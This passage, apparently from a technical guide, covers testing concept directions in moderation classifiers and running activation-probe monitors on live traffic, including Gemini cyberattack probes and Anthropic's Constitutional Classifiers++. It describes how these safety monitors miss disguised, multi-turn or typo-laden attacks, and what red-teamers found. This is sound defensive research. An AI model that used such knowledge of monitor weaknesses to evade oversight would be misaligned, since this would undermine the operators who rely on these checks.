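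The share of sensitivities that are positive ignores the size of the effect. For example, sensitivities of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and −5 give a share of 0.75. Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) therefore added a second measure in *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, their paper on abuse classifiers. This measure is the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the number of texts.

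The share becomes almost useless just before a linear head. There, as Aslam, Chattha and colleagues (2026), in *E-TCAV*, prove, the gradient is the same for every text:

h(a) = w·a + b, so ∇h(a) = w and S(x) = w·v

The TCAV score is then 1 if w·v is positive and 0 otherwise. A concept direction with a cosine of 0.01 to the classifier's weights gets the same score as one with a cosine of 0.9. In a two-category classifier, using the probability instead of the raw score doesn't change the TCAV score, because it only multiplies each gradient by a positive number.

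If v is a difference of means, the result at this layer can be computed without activations, because w·(μ₁ − μ₀) is the average toxic score of the texts with the concept minus that of the texts without it. A TCAV score of 1 therefore means only that the classifier gives the threats in the contrast set higher scores on average than the other texts. If those threats also contain more swear words, the swearing alone could explain the result.

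The team should use an earlier layer, with nonlinear operations between it and the verdict. RoBERTa's standard classification head contains a nonlinear step, so the output of the last encoder layer qualifies, but it may not be early enough. Aslam and colleagues tested three concepts on a RoBERTa classifier for toxic Wikipedia comments. With differences of means, the TCAV scores at each of the last five layers agreed perfectly with those just before the final weights. Aslam and colleagues see this as a reason to compute only the final score, which takes less computation. It also implies that the scores at those five layers were practically 0 or 1 too. A middle layer is a better starting point, and the team should check that the sensitivities there vary between texts.

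Testing one layer isn't enough, because another layer can give a different result. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) measured how consistent the direction of significant TCAV scores was across eight layers of an image classifier. The average consistency was 0.868, but 13 of 96 combinations of concept and category scored below 0.5.

### Random variation in TCAV scores

A direction computed from meaningless examples also gets a TCAV score. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues recompute the direction many times, typically 500, each time using a new random sample of texts that lack the concept. They then test whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5.

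Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, show that the variance of the direction falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. But the variance of the TCAV score may not fall at all if many texts have a sensitivity near zero, because tiny errors in the direction then determine the signs of those sensitivities. At a linear head, a concept with no true effect could score 1 in one run and 0 in the next, however large the samples. Averaging the score over s runs reduces its variance in proportion to 1/s.

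*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count with a smooth score, the average of Φ(αS(x)), where S(x) is the sensitivity for text x and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With α = 1, a sensitivity of 0.01 counts as 0.504 and a sensitivity of 3 as 0.999. Texts on which the concept has almost no effect therefore pull the score towards 0.5, and their values no longer flip between 0 and 1.

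Repeating the calculation with new random texts doesn't change the texts with the concept. If those 50 texts happen to share an irrelevant property, it affects all 500 runs and can make the result significant. A stricter control is to repeat the calculation with many arbitrary sets of 50 comments in place of the concept texts. The average sensitivity for threat should be larger than the averages for nearly all of these sets.

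### Steering against random directions

Steering takes a larger step. While the classifier runs, the team changes each activation to

x → x + αv

and records the change in the classifier's toxic score (the probe's own score is bound to rise) and in the share of comments flagged. A sensible value for α is the distance between the two group averages, which moves a typical harmless comment about as far as adding a threat would. Much larger steps may take activations outside their normal range, where the classifier's behaviour is poor evidence of how it treats real comments.

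The control is a set of random directions of the same length. Suppose steering towards threat causes the classifier to flag 60 of 200 harmless comments, while each of 99 random directions causes it to flag at most 14. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random directions with at least as large an effect) / (1 + number of random directions)

which here is 1/100. Random directions spread evenly over all coordinates are easy to beat because the classifier is insensitive to most of them. Directions from the covariance-matched null are a harder test. The team should also steer with a content-free contrast, such as reported versus ordinary comments.

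Even where steering works on average, it can have no effect or the opposite effect on some texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studied a Llama-2 chat model on 36 datasets of assistant behaviour and personality. Earlier work had found that steering worked much better on some of these datasets than on others. Steering was more reliable when the activation differences within the training pairs pointed in similar directions, and when the steering direction separated the two groups well. A team can measure both properties before steering. It should also report the share of comments whose toxic score moved the wrong way.

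A successful steering test shows that moving an activation along the concept direction can change the verdict, but not that the classifier normally relies on that direction. Suppose a classifier uses only the first number of a two-number activation, and the concept direction is (0.6, 0.8). A step of 10 in this direction raises the first number by 6, which may be enough to flip most verdicts even though the direction's larger component has no effect on the classifier.

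### Ablation

The ablation formula given earlier sets the component along the concept direction to its average. In the example just described, if the average activation is zero, ablation moves a threat at (2, 0) to (1.28, −0.96). The number that the classifier reads falls by only 36%, which is the square of the direction's cosine with what the classifier reads (0.6² = 0.36). If the classifier flags everything above 1, the threat stays flagged. The same direction can therefore pass a strong steering test and fail an ablation test.

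Random directions are a weak control for ablation because removing one hardly changes the activations. *Geometric Evolution Maps* tested its concept directions in 29 language models. Ablating the concept direction reduced the separation between texts with and without the concept by 66.3% on average, compared with 0.07% for random directions. The paper notes that 0.07% is about what chance predicts, since one random direction among thousands captures very little of the information in the activations. The experiment measured separation in the activations, so it doesn't show an effect on the models' output. For testing effects on a classifier's verdicts, a better control is the one described earlier, which moves each activation the same distance as the ablation but in a random direction.

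The team should also ablate the threat direction in toxic comments that contain no threat, such as insults. If ablation makes the classifier miss insults as often as it makes it miss threats, the direction probably encodes general hostility.

### Removing the filter or the pattern

The result also depends on whether the team removes the filter or the pattern. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* derives the difference from covariances. Let t be 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for the others, and let c be the vector of covariances between t and each coordinate of the activation. The covariance between t and the score of a linear probe with weights w is w·c. If c is zero, this covariance is zero for every linear probe, so the activations contain no linear information about the concept.

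The difference of means is a multiple of c, so the pattern points along c. Removing a direction u of length 1 changes the covariances to

c − (u·c)u

This is zero only if u points along c. Removing the pattern therefore removes all the linear information about the concept, while removing a filter that points in a different direction leaves some that another linear probe can find.

In the earlier example, the activations were s(1, 0) + d(1, 1), where s is threat and d is bluntness. The pattern was (1, 0) and the filter was (1, −1). Removing the filter turns the activation into (0.5s + d, 0.5s + d), so a classifier that reads the first number still receives half of the threat signal. An auditor who saw few verdicts change might wrongly conclude that the classifier makes little use of threat. Removing the pattern leaves (0, d), which contains no threat.

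However, removing the pattern also deletes the bluntness from the first number. A blunt, harmless comment at (3, 3) becomes (0, 3), so its verdict may change even though it never contained a threat. LEACE, a method that Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, avoids this by using both directions. With activations measured from their average, it computes

x → x − (g·x)v

where v is the pattern and g is the filter, scaled so that g·v = 1. The filter determines how much threat is present, and the method subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the example, this leaves d(1, 1), with the bluntness intact. LEACE is therefore the better test of whether a classifier uses a concept, provided the team has enough texts to estimate the filter well.

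The bird experiment also supports using the pattern. The researchers froze the image model and trained a classifier on its activations while penalising the influence of one direction. Accuracy in the worst group was about 90% when that direction was the difference of means and about 80% when it was the weights of a logistic regression probe. Penalising the probe weights apparently left the classifier more ways to use the background.

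### Nonlinear traces

A concept can remain in the activations even after erasure has removed all linear information about it. Suppose that threats then lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless comments at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so the difference of means is zero. But multiplying the two coordinates gives 1 for every threat and −1 for every harmless comment, and a later layer could compute something similar.

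The bird study found such a trace when it applied LEACE to the background at layer 9 while the image model continued to train. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44, and a newly fitted linear probe reached only 0.59. A nonlinear probe still scored above 0.98, and linear probes could detect the background again within two layers. The activations for the two backgrounds now had equal means but different covariances.

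In that experiment, training allowed the later layers to adapt to the erasure. A finished classifier can't adapt, so its later layers may be unable to use what remains of the concept. But the trace doesn't depend on adaptation. In a small simulated network from the same paper, a nonlinear probe could recover the concept almost perfectly right after the first erasure.

An ablation that doesn't change the verdict is weak evidence that the classifier ignores the concept. Before concluding that it does, the team should fit new linear and nonlinear probes at the ablated layer, and linear probes at the layers after it. If any of these probes can recover the concept, the concept may still affect the verdict. The team should also ablate the direction at every token, since attention can copy the concept from tokens that weren't ablated. An unchanged verdict is stronger evidence when the ablation is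 just before a linear head, because a linear head can't use a trace of the concept that exists only in the covariances.

### When the tests disagree

In a small study posted on a forum in 2026, a single author compared detection, steering and ablation for refusal and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with users regardless of the facts) in chat models. The author computed each direction both as a difference of means and with logistic regression. The study reports AUROCs of at least 0.91 and successful steering throughout, although it also lists an AUROC of 0.49 for the difference of means on Mistral. Ablation worked in only some cases.

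The last column of the table compares the difference of means with a corrected version, which is recomputed after removing the direction of greatest variance within the two groups.

| Model and behaviour | Ablating the difference of means | Ablating the logistic regression direction | Cosine between plain and corrected difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, refusal | Worked | Worked | At least 0.92 |
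| Llama-3, sycophancy | Worked | No effect | 1.00 |
| Gemma-2, refusal | Refusals rose by 3 points | Worked | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B, refusal | Failed | Failed at three of four checkpoints | 0.12 |

Ablating the plain difference of means worked only where the cosine was high. The author attributes the failures to directions that mostly reflected a high-variance confound, such as sentence length or formality, so that ablation removed the confound and left most of the behaviour's own direction in place. On Gemma-2, ablating the corrected direction lowered the refusal rate by 17 percentage points.

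These results are consistent with the case for removing the pattern, because that case depends on the contrast set isolating the concept. When the set doesn't isolate it, the difference of means includes a confound, and a filter may work better, as it did on Gemma-2.

A low cosine is a useful warning sign because it takes little work to compute. The author suggests using the corrected direction when the cosine is below 0.80, but chose this threshold from the study's own results, which included no cosines between 0.55 and 0.92. A high cosine doesn't rule out a confound with a small variance. In a fine-tuned classifier, a low cosine could also mean that the correction removed part of the verdict. The study covers only four model families and two behaviours, and it measured what chat models write, so the threshold may not suit moderation classifiers.

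Earlier work on GPT-J, an open language model, also found that directions from ordinary probes mostly failed in interventions. Fabien, then at the auditing organisation SaferAI, took pairs of sentences that differed only in "his" or "her" and swapped the components of their activations along a gender direction. If the model used that direction, its predictions should have followed the swap. A direction trained on the outcomes of such swaps did well, but Fabien later reported that this method worked much less well on automatically generated pairs, and that ablating the gender direction did not consistently reduce bias on benchmarks. A direction trained on interventions may therefore not work on other texts.

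### Many directions can have the same effect

Even a successful steering test can't identify the direction that a classifier uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, prove this for steps small enough that the output changes in proportion to the step. Let J be the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each coordinate of the activation. A step αv changes the outputs by about αJv. If v₀ is a direction with Jv₀ = 0, then

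J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect on the output, however different the two vectors are.

The problem is especially severe for a classifier with a single toxicity score, because J then has only one row, the gradient. In a space of 768 coordinates, 767 independent directions leave a given text's score unchanged to a first approximation. At the input to a linear head, they leave it exactly unchanged, and the directions are the same for every text. For example, if the head's weights are (1, 0, 0), the steps (1, 0, 0) and (1, 5, −3) change every score by the same amount. At earlier layers the gradient differs between texts, so fewer directions leave every text's score unchanged.

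Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested steering for five traits, such as formality and sentiment, in two chat models. Adding random perpendicular vectors to the steering vector made little difference to the output, which is unsurprising, since most random directions have little effect in such large spaces. Comparing the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations gave a stronger result. The cosines between these two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet their effects always differed by less than 0.27 standard deviations. However, two vectors that both steer weakly would also produce similar outputs, so such a comparison should report each vector's effect relative to no steering.

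Steering alone therefore supports a claim about the effect of adding v to the activations, but not the claim that v is the classifier's threat direction. Ablation can narrow the possibilities, because ablating (1, 0, 0) removes a different part of the activations than ablating (1, 5, −3), even though steering with either vector has the same effect on the score.

Matched pairs provide further evidence because they show how the activations move when the text itself changes. Let a₀ be the activation of a harmless comment and a₁ that of its threatening counterpart. The team moves a₀ along v until its component in that direction matches that of a₁, which gives a new activation a*. The share of the change in the toxic score that this direction accounts for is

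share = (h(a*) − h(a₀)) / (h(a₁) − h(a₀))

Suppose the harmless comment scores −1 and the threatening one 2. If changing only the component along v raises the harmless comment's score to 1.1, the share is 2.1/3, or 70%. Over many pairs, the team should divide the average numerator by the average denominator, because a pair with almost equal scores can give an extreme share. A large share is good evidence that the verdict's response to the change in wording passes through v. The pairs still need to differ only in the concept, because the calculation can't separate threat from anything else that changes with it.

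### Reporting mixed results

Before interpreting a negative result, the team should run the same test on a direction known to affect the classification, such as the average activation of flagged comments minus that of unflagged ones. If steering and ablating even this direction hardly change the classification, the test is too weak.

The table shows which statement each combination of results supports, assuming that the test works and the probe has a good AUROC on texts from a new source. "Effect" means an effect clearly larger than that of the random controls.

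| Steering | Ablation | Supported statement | What to check next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect | Effect | The verdicts on these texts depend partly on this direction | Whether comments without the concept change as much |
| Effect | No effect | A push can change the verdict, but there is no sign of normal reliance on the direction | The cosine with the corrected direction, and traces at other tokens and layers |
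| No effect | Effect | The verdicts depend on something that the ablation removed | Whether LEACE gives the same result |
| No effect | No effect | The concept is readable, with no sign of use at this layer | Other layers, and a direction from another contrast set |

The report should give the size of each effect next to the range for the controls. For example, a team might write that ablating the threat direction at layer 6 reduced the share of threats flagged from 82% to 64%, while random changes of equal size left it between 79% and 83%. The team should add that the same ablation reduced the share of insults flagged from 77% to 75%, and that the direction accounted for 40% of the score difference in matched pairs. These figures would support the claim that the classifier uses the concept of threat, but would also show that much of its response to threatening comments comes from something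 other than this direction.

The team should list every layer, direction and step size it tried, including those that had no effect, because the best of many results is partly due to luck.

An average effect doesn't explain why the classifier flagged a particular comment. If someone appeals a decision, the team can ablate the direction in that comment's activations and report how much its toxic score changes, along with the changes from the random controls.

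## Running concept probes on live moderation traffic

The checks described so far use fixed collections of texts. On a live platform, almost all messages are harmless, so even a probe that tracks its concept well can produce mostly false flags. The mix of messages also changes from week to week, which can triple the false positive rate even if the probe stays the same.

### Thresholds when harm is rare

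Suppose a platform receives a million messages, of which 1,000 are harmful. A probe with a recall of 80% (the share of harmful messages it flags) and a false positive rate of 1% flags 800 harmful messages and 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones, so only 7.4% of its flags are correct. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) report a similar recall and false positive rate in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*. They had Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 assess each of its own conversations after replying. At a false positive rate of 1%, it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged.

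Raising the threshold until the false positive rate is 0.1% leaves 999 false flags but also lowers recall. If the scores of both groups are normally distributed with the same spread, recall falls to 53%, and about 35% of the flags are correct. Even then, a platform that removed every flagged message would remove more harmless messages than harmful ones, so a probe with these error rates is more useful for choosing which messages get a closer look.

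The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Anthropic says its classifiers block a safety margin of requests as a precaution, though most of these requests are harmless. It made this margin larger for Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models, accepting more false positives.

### Google's probes for Gemini

The cyberattack probes that Kramár and colleagues trained read only the user's input to Gemini 2.5 Flash, not the reply. The training data consisted mainly of short prompts:

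- ordinary coding and chat traffic with personal information removed
- harmless security questions that resemble attacks
- attack requests that security experts had selected and labelled
- synthetic conversations over several turns, some harmful and some not

The ordinary traffic for validation and testing came from a different Google product than the traffic for training.

The researchers chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of two error rates on short validation prompts, with a weight of 50 for false positives on ordinary traffic and 5 for missed attacks. Flagging another 0.1% of ordinary prompts therefore counted as much as missing another 1% of attacks. On the example platform, those percentages are 999 false flags and 10 missed attacks, so lowering the threshold is worthwhile only if it adds fewer than about 100 false flags for each additional attack it catches.

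Long prompts caused the largest failure. The harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In a prompt of that length, averaging the token scores almost completely dilutes a short harmful request. Attention weighting has the same weakness. If one harmful token gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, it holds half of the total in a 1,000-token prompt but only 0.1% in a 900,000-token prompt.

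Taking the highest token score prevents dilution but gives a long prompt many more chances to trigger a false flag. For example, if each token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a 1,000-token prompt has a 0.1% chance of a false flag, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected combines the two approaches. A small neural network transforms each token's activation, and an attention head then gives the token a value v and a weight α. For every window of ten consecutive tokens, the probe computes

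window score = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

and takes the highest window score in the prompt. A harmful passage no longer competes for weight with the rest of the prompt, and a single stray token has less influence than it would alone. The probe uses ten such heads by default.

| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Short attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean of all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 13.7% |
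| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 10.0% |
| Attention probe, highest token per head | 0.0% | 44.0% | 8.4% |
| Attention probe, highest window (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 8.6% |

Training on long prompts also solved the problem, but it cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the accelerators' memory. The selected probe still had weaknesses that windows do not address. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns and 42% of attacks that a language model had disguised, while Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%.

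The researchers therefore also tested a cascade with two thresholds. The system accepts prompts that score below the lower threshold, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the rest to a language model. Sending about 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, although the error bars are wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model.

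All these figures come from test sets. Some of the test prompts were samples of real traffic, and the findings informed the probes Google deployed, but the paper gives no flag rate or error rate for the deployed system.

### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a second system and includes a measurement on live traffic. The system guards Anthropic's Claude models against attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of all layers at every token, including the tokens of the reply as the model writes it. The system smooths the scores with a running average so that one stray token cannot trigger a flag.

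Each label used to train such a probe covers a whole exchange, but the harmful part may come late. An ordinary loss would therefore push the probe to score the harmless opening as suspicious. Cunningham and colleagues instead weight each token's loss by e^score, divided by the sum of e^score over all tokens. If a harmful exchange has two tokens, with scores of −4 and 2, the second gets 99.8% of the weight, so scoring the first as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm.

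When the smoothed score exceeds a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a second classifier, which Anthropic fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −4 combine to give −0.7, so a confident second classifier can outweigh the probe. Combining them helps because they make different mistakes. On attempts by hired testers, the probe's scores correlated less with the external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Used alone, the probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests, which suggests that it responds partly to the topic.

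From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, scoring real exchanges without acting on the results. The probe, which is the system's first stage, escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The probe's rate would be too high if it blocked users, but a mistaken escalation only uses extra computation.

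The refusal rate is usually compared with 0.38% for the first version of the system, a reduction of 87%. That baseline is uncertain. Anthropic's account of the first version reported that the rise in refusals on production traffic was not statistically significant. Cunningham and colleagues list a rate of only 0.073% for the previous generation as they implemented it, which would make the reduction about a third. Their two-stage system without a probe had an even lower rate, 0.036%. The probe's clearest contribution is therefore to reduce computation. The system with the probe used about an eighth of the computation of the two-stage system and a fortieth of that of a single classifier that reads every exchange in full. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system added roughly 1% to computation for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, compared with 23.7% for the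 first version.

The company's post describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Some of those queries may have been harmful, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system would have wrongly refused. Live traffic also doesn't show how much harm the system missed, because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges it contained. The evidence on missed attacks comes from hired testers, who found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. The lower rate is encouraging, but one case is too few to establish a difference. The testers also found no method that worked on all eight target questions.

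### Drift without a change in harm

A threshold is correct only for the traffic the team set it on. If harmless scores are normally distributed, a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If all harmless scores then rise by half a standard deviation, the threshold is only 1.83 standard deviations above the new average, and the false positive rate rises to about 3.4%. On the example platform, false flags increase from 9,990 to about 33,900. The relative increase is larger for stricter thresholds. For example, a rate of 0.1% would rise almost fivefold, to 0.48%.

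The AUROC may not reveal any of this, as with the over-flagging that Tsatsos found after moving probes to distilled models.

Such drift does not require any change in harm. If the average activation moves by a vector δ, the average score moves by

w·δ = Σ (w·uᵢ)(uᵢ·δ)

where the uᵢ are the principal components. A dominant direction can make its term large even if the probe gives that direction little weight. Suppose that harmless scores have a standard deviation of 1, that activations have a spread of 10 along the dominant direction, and that the probe's weight along it is 0.05. The direction then accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the scores. But if a change in traffic moves the average by 10 along this direction, every score rises by 0.5 on average, enough to produce the 3.4%.

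A change in comment length can do this when the probe averages over tokens, and a platform could cause such a change by raising its character limit. In the earlier example of a coordinate with a value of 8,000 at the start token and nearly 0 elsewhere, the average is about 400 for a 20-token comment and 200 for a 40-token comment. If the probe has a weight of −0.0025 on that coordinate, doubling the typical length from 20 to 40 tokens raises the scores by about 0.5.

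Changes in language and format can have similar effects. Some dominant directions reflect word frequency or subject matter, so comments in a newly supported language may have different values along them. An app update that puts a quoted message above every reply changes the punctuation and moves the first line break, where very large activations can occur. Scores can also rise when new users write more bluntly, because some guards treat bluntness as harm.

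Often only part of the traffic changes. Suppose 10% of messages now come from speakers of a new language, and their harmless messages score 1.5 standard deviations higher than everyone else's. The overall false positive rate rises to 2.9%, but for these users it is 20%. A team that monitors only the overall rate could raise the threshold for everyone, which would reduce recall and still leave these users with a much higher false positive rate than the rest.

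### Typos and the choice of token

Small changes within a message can also move its score. In *Latent Undertow*, David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) measured how ordinary typing errors affect three chat models with roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters. Replacing one letter with its neighbour on the keyboard rotated the activation at the affected token by 43 to 56 degrees on average and left its length almost unchanged. The rotation shrank to less than 15% of its initial size after about ten more tokens. A typo therefore matters most when it is close to the token the probe reads.

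To measure the consequences, they trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to separate malicious from harmless prompts, using 168,440 texts from 29 datasets. They then made an average of 3.3 small edits per message, such as typos and altered punctuation, mostly near the end. For a linear probe on the last token of the user's message, recall at a 1% false positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993, so a team tracking only AUROC would hardly have noticed the drop in recall.

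| Tokens the probe reads | Loss of recall: a few edits near the end | Loss of recall: a typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 12.0 points | 6.9 points |
| Mean of the last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Mean of all tokens, nonlinear probe | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| All tokens, attention weights | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| All tokens, highest per head | 0.5 | 3.9 |

Using a more powerful, nonlinear probe on the last token did not help, as it still lost 12.5 points. Averaging over tokens protects against a few errors but does badly when errors occur throughout the text, because it cannot give less weight to the damaged tokens. Attention weights and maximum scores held up best in both conditions.

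A team that wants to keep a single-token probe can have it read a token further from the user's typing. David and colleagues had the model process a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the message, read the activation at the end of that text, and discarded the text before the model replied. A probe trained and tested this way lost 0.6 points, compared with 3.7 points for the original probe trained on texts with typos. Processing the added text took less than 4 milliseconds for a single request and 71 to 135 milliseconds for a batch of 32.

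The edits are a stress test, since no one measured whether real users make this combination of errors. The probe results also come from a single model. Switching to new data sources hurt detection more than the typos did. Even without typos, the last-token probe caught only 38.9% of malicious prompts from datasets left out of training, at a recalibrated false positive rate of 1%. The fixed text raised this to 47.2%, still far too low to rely on.

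### Rounding differences between servers

The same message can get a slightly different score on a different server. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which a GPU adds numbers can change the total, and that order can depend on the batch size, the number of messages it processes together. Operators also choose how precisely to store numbers, for example in 32 bits or in a 16-bit format such as bfloat16 or float16. In *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, Khatri (2026) trained 768 probes for sentiment and spam on activations from three open-weight models. Khatri trained each probe at a batch size of 4 and one precision, then tested it at other batch sizes and precisions.

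For probes that read the last token of the prompt, 0.076% of verdicts changed, and accuracy changed by at most 0.47 percentage points. When only the batch size varied and the numbers were 32-bit, no verdicts changed in 201,960 comparisons. The changes affected texts whose scores were almost exactly at the threshold, and they went in both directions about equally often.

For probes that read the model's own reply, 2.8% of verdicts changed, mostly because the reply itself changed. Rounding can tip the choice between two almost equally likely words, and the model then continues with different text. In bfloat16, changing the batch size made a quarter of the replies diverge by the twentieth token. When the logged tokens of two replies differed, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.12 to 0.15% when they matched.

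A team can train a probe on prompts with one batch size and use it with another. A team that monitors replies should store the original reply with its score, because running the prompt again for an appeal may produce a different reply and a different verdict. When comparing two set-ups, the team should also count how many verdicts change. The change in accuracy understated this number by a factor of two to nine, because newly correct verdicts offset newly wrong ones.

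A much larger failure occurred in Gemma-3-4B, where some activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number float16 can represent, and 80% of the stored activations and outputs became unusable. A model with very large activations needs a number format with a wider range, and a monitoring system should report an error when a score is missing or infinite rather than classify the message as harmless.

### Model updates and probes that move between models

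Changing the model's weights is riskier than changing the server. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, tested whether unchanged probes still work after routine updates. Quantisation, which stores the weights with fewer bits, had little effect on most probes. Fine-tuning only a small number of parameters often made them unreliable, though the effect varied greatly between probes. In most of these cases the model still encoded the concept, but no longer along the probe's direction. Duan recommends testing every probe after the weights change, then trying to realign the new activations with the old ones, which needs no labels, and retraining the probes that still fail.

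When a platform replaces its model with an unrelated one, the old weight vector is useless, because the new activations may have a different number of coordinates and the same coordinate no longer means the same thing. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* describes a way to carry a probe over. Both models process the same set of anchor texts, a₁ to aₖ. Each new text x then becomes a list of k angles:

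coordinate j = arccos( g(x)·g(aⱼ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖g(aⱼ)‖) )

Here g joins the activations from all layers into one long vector. With 600 anchors, every text becomes 600 angles, one per anchor, regardless of the model's size. A probe trained on one model's angles can therefore score another model's. The new model has to process the anchors once, but they don't need labels.

The paper tested this on probes that predict whether a guard model would label an exchange unsafe. After a move between models, the probes kept on average 85.0% of the margin by which their AUROC exceeded chance. On BeaverTails, a safety dataset, the AUROC fell from 0.949 to 0.864. Moves to unrelated model families were less reliable. On the same dataset, the AUROC was 0.792 for OLMo-3-7B and 0.575 for GPT-OSS-20B. These two estimates are imprecise because few unsafe replies were available. Recall at a fixed false positive rate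 of 10%, which is closer to what a moderation team needs, fell more than AUROC did.

The angles also have the weaknesses of uncentred cosines described earlier. A transferred probe is best used as a ranking tool for the first days after a model change, while the team collects labels for a new probe.

### A monitoring routine

For every message, or a large random sample, the system should log the probe's score and the activation's position along the first five to ten principal components. The team should compute these components once, on reference traffic, and keep them fixed, because recalculating them could change the logged positions even if the messages hadn't changed. The system should also log the message's length, language and source, the versions of the model and prompt template, and the numerical precision.

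The average score gives an earlier warning of drift than the number of false flags. In a sample of 1,000 messages, a drift of 0.1 standard deviations is about three times the standard error of the average. The same drift raises the expected number of false flags only from 10 to 13, a difference that could easily occur by chance. The team doesn't need labels for this check, because harmful messages are only 0.1% of traffic and barely affect the average. It should run the check separately for each language, source and range of message lengths.

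When the average score changes, the formula for drift shows how much each component contributed. For each component, the team multiplies the change in average position along it by the probe's weight on it. If the score has risen by 0.5 and the first component accounts for 0.45 of that, the team can check whether length, language or format changed at the same time. For example, comparing old and new messages of the same length shows whether length explains the shift.

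| What the log and reviewers show | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The average score and a dominant component move together, and reviewers find no more harm than before | Length, language or format | Recalibrate, and add the new kind of text to the contrast set |
| More messages have very high scores, the average hardly moves, and reviewers confirm the harm | A real increase in harm | Keep the threshold |
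| Many components jump on the same day | A new model, prompt template or server set-up | Stop using the old threshold, then test the probe again |
| The log looks normal, but users report more harm that the probe missed | A new form of harm or evasion | Collect positive examples and refit |

To recalibrate for a false positive rate of 1%, the team can draw 10,000 recent messages at random and sort them by score. Reviewers then label them from the top until they have found 100 harmless ones, and the team sets the threshold just below the score of the hundredth. In the example, they would read about 108 messages. The resulting false positive rate has a standard error of about 0.1 percentage points. For a rate of 0.05%, the same relative precision would require 200,000 messages, but reviewers would still need to find only 100 harmless ones.

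The sample needs to include messages that the current threshold flags. If the team treats only unflagged messages as harmless, each new threshold will flag the top 1% of the messages that the previous one left unflagged. The false positive rate would be about 2% after one such recalibration and 10% after ten, even if the traffic stayed the same.

Recalibration controls false positives but can lower recall. If the harmless scores have drifted up by half a standard deviation and the harmful scores have stayed the same, restoring the 1% false-positive rate reduces recall from 80% to 63%. The team should therefore keep adding recent confirmed harmful messages to a test set and measure recall at each new threshold. If recall has fallen too far, the probe needs new training examples.

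After every model update, the team should recompute the activations for the stored contrast set with the new model and refit the probe. It should also repeat the search for dominant directions and the controls on a second source, since an update can change both. The new probe can then run in shadow mode beside the old system for a few weeks, while reviewers label a random sample of the messages on which the two disagree. If the old probe can't read the new model's activations, the team can keep the old model running on a sample of traffic for the comparison.

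## What audits of moderation classifiers have found

Recalibrating a moderation classifier's threshold when traffic drifts doesn't help people whose harmless posts always score higher than everyone else's, and it doesn't catch harmful messages that always score low. Three audits have examined whether such errors are caused by negative emotion, word patterns such as identity terms, or the bluntness of a request.

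### Negative emotion as proof of abuse

Abusive comments often contain words such as "disgusting", but so do comments that condemn abuse. Nejadgholi and colleagues tested whether three public RoBERTa classifiers flag any text that expresses negative emotion, whatever the context. They call the classifiers Civil Comments, Jigsaw and TweetEval, after their training data.

They began with a test that needs no activations. HateCheck, a collection of test sentences, supplied 140 hateful sentences that describe a group as disgusting or vile and 140 harmless ones that object to such descriptions. They measured each classifier's accuracy at every threshold and defined

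false sufficiency = 1 − area under the curve of accuracy against threshold

With equal numbers of hateful and harmless sentences, this simplifies to

false sufficiency = (1 − gap) / 2

where the gap is the average abuse probability of the hateful sentences minus that of the harmless ones. A perfect classifier gets 0, and one that gives both kinds of sentence the same scores gets 0.5. Jigsaw got 0.40, Civil Comments 0.41 and TweetEval 0.50. The gaps were therefore about 20 percentage points, 18 points and zero. Over a wide range of thresholds, all three classifiers flagged most of the harmless sentences.

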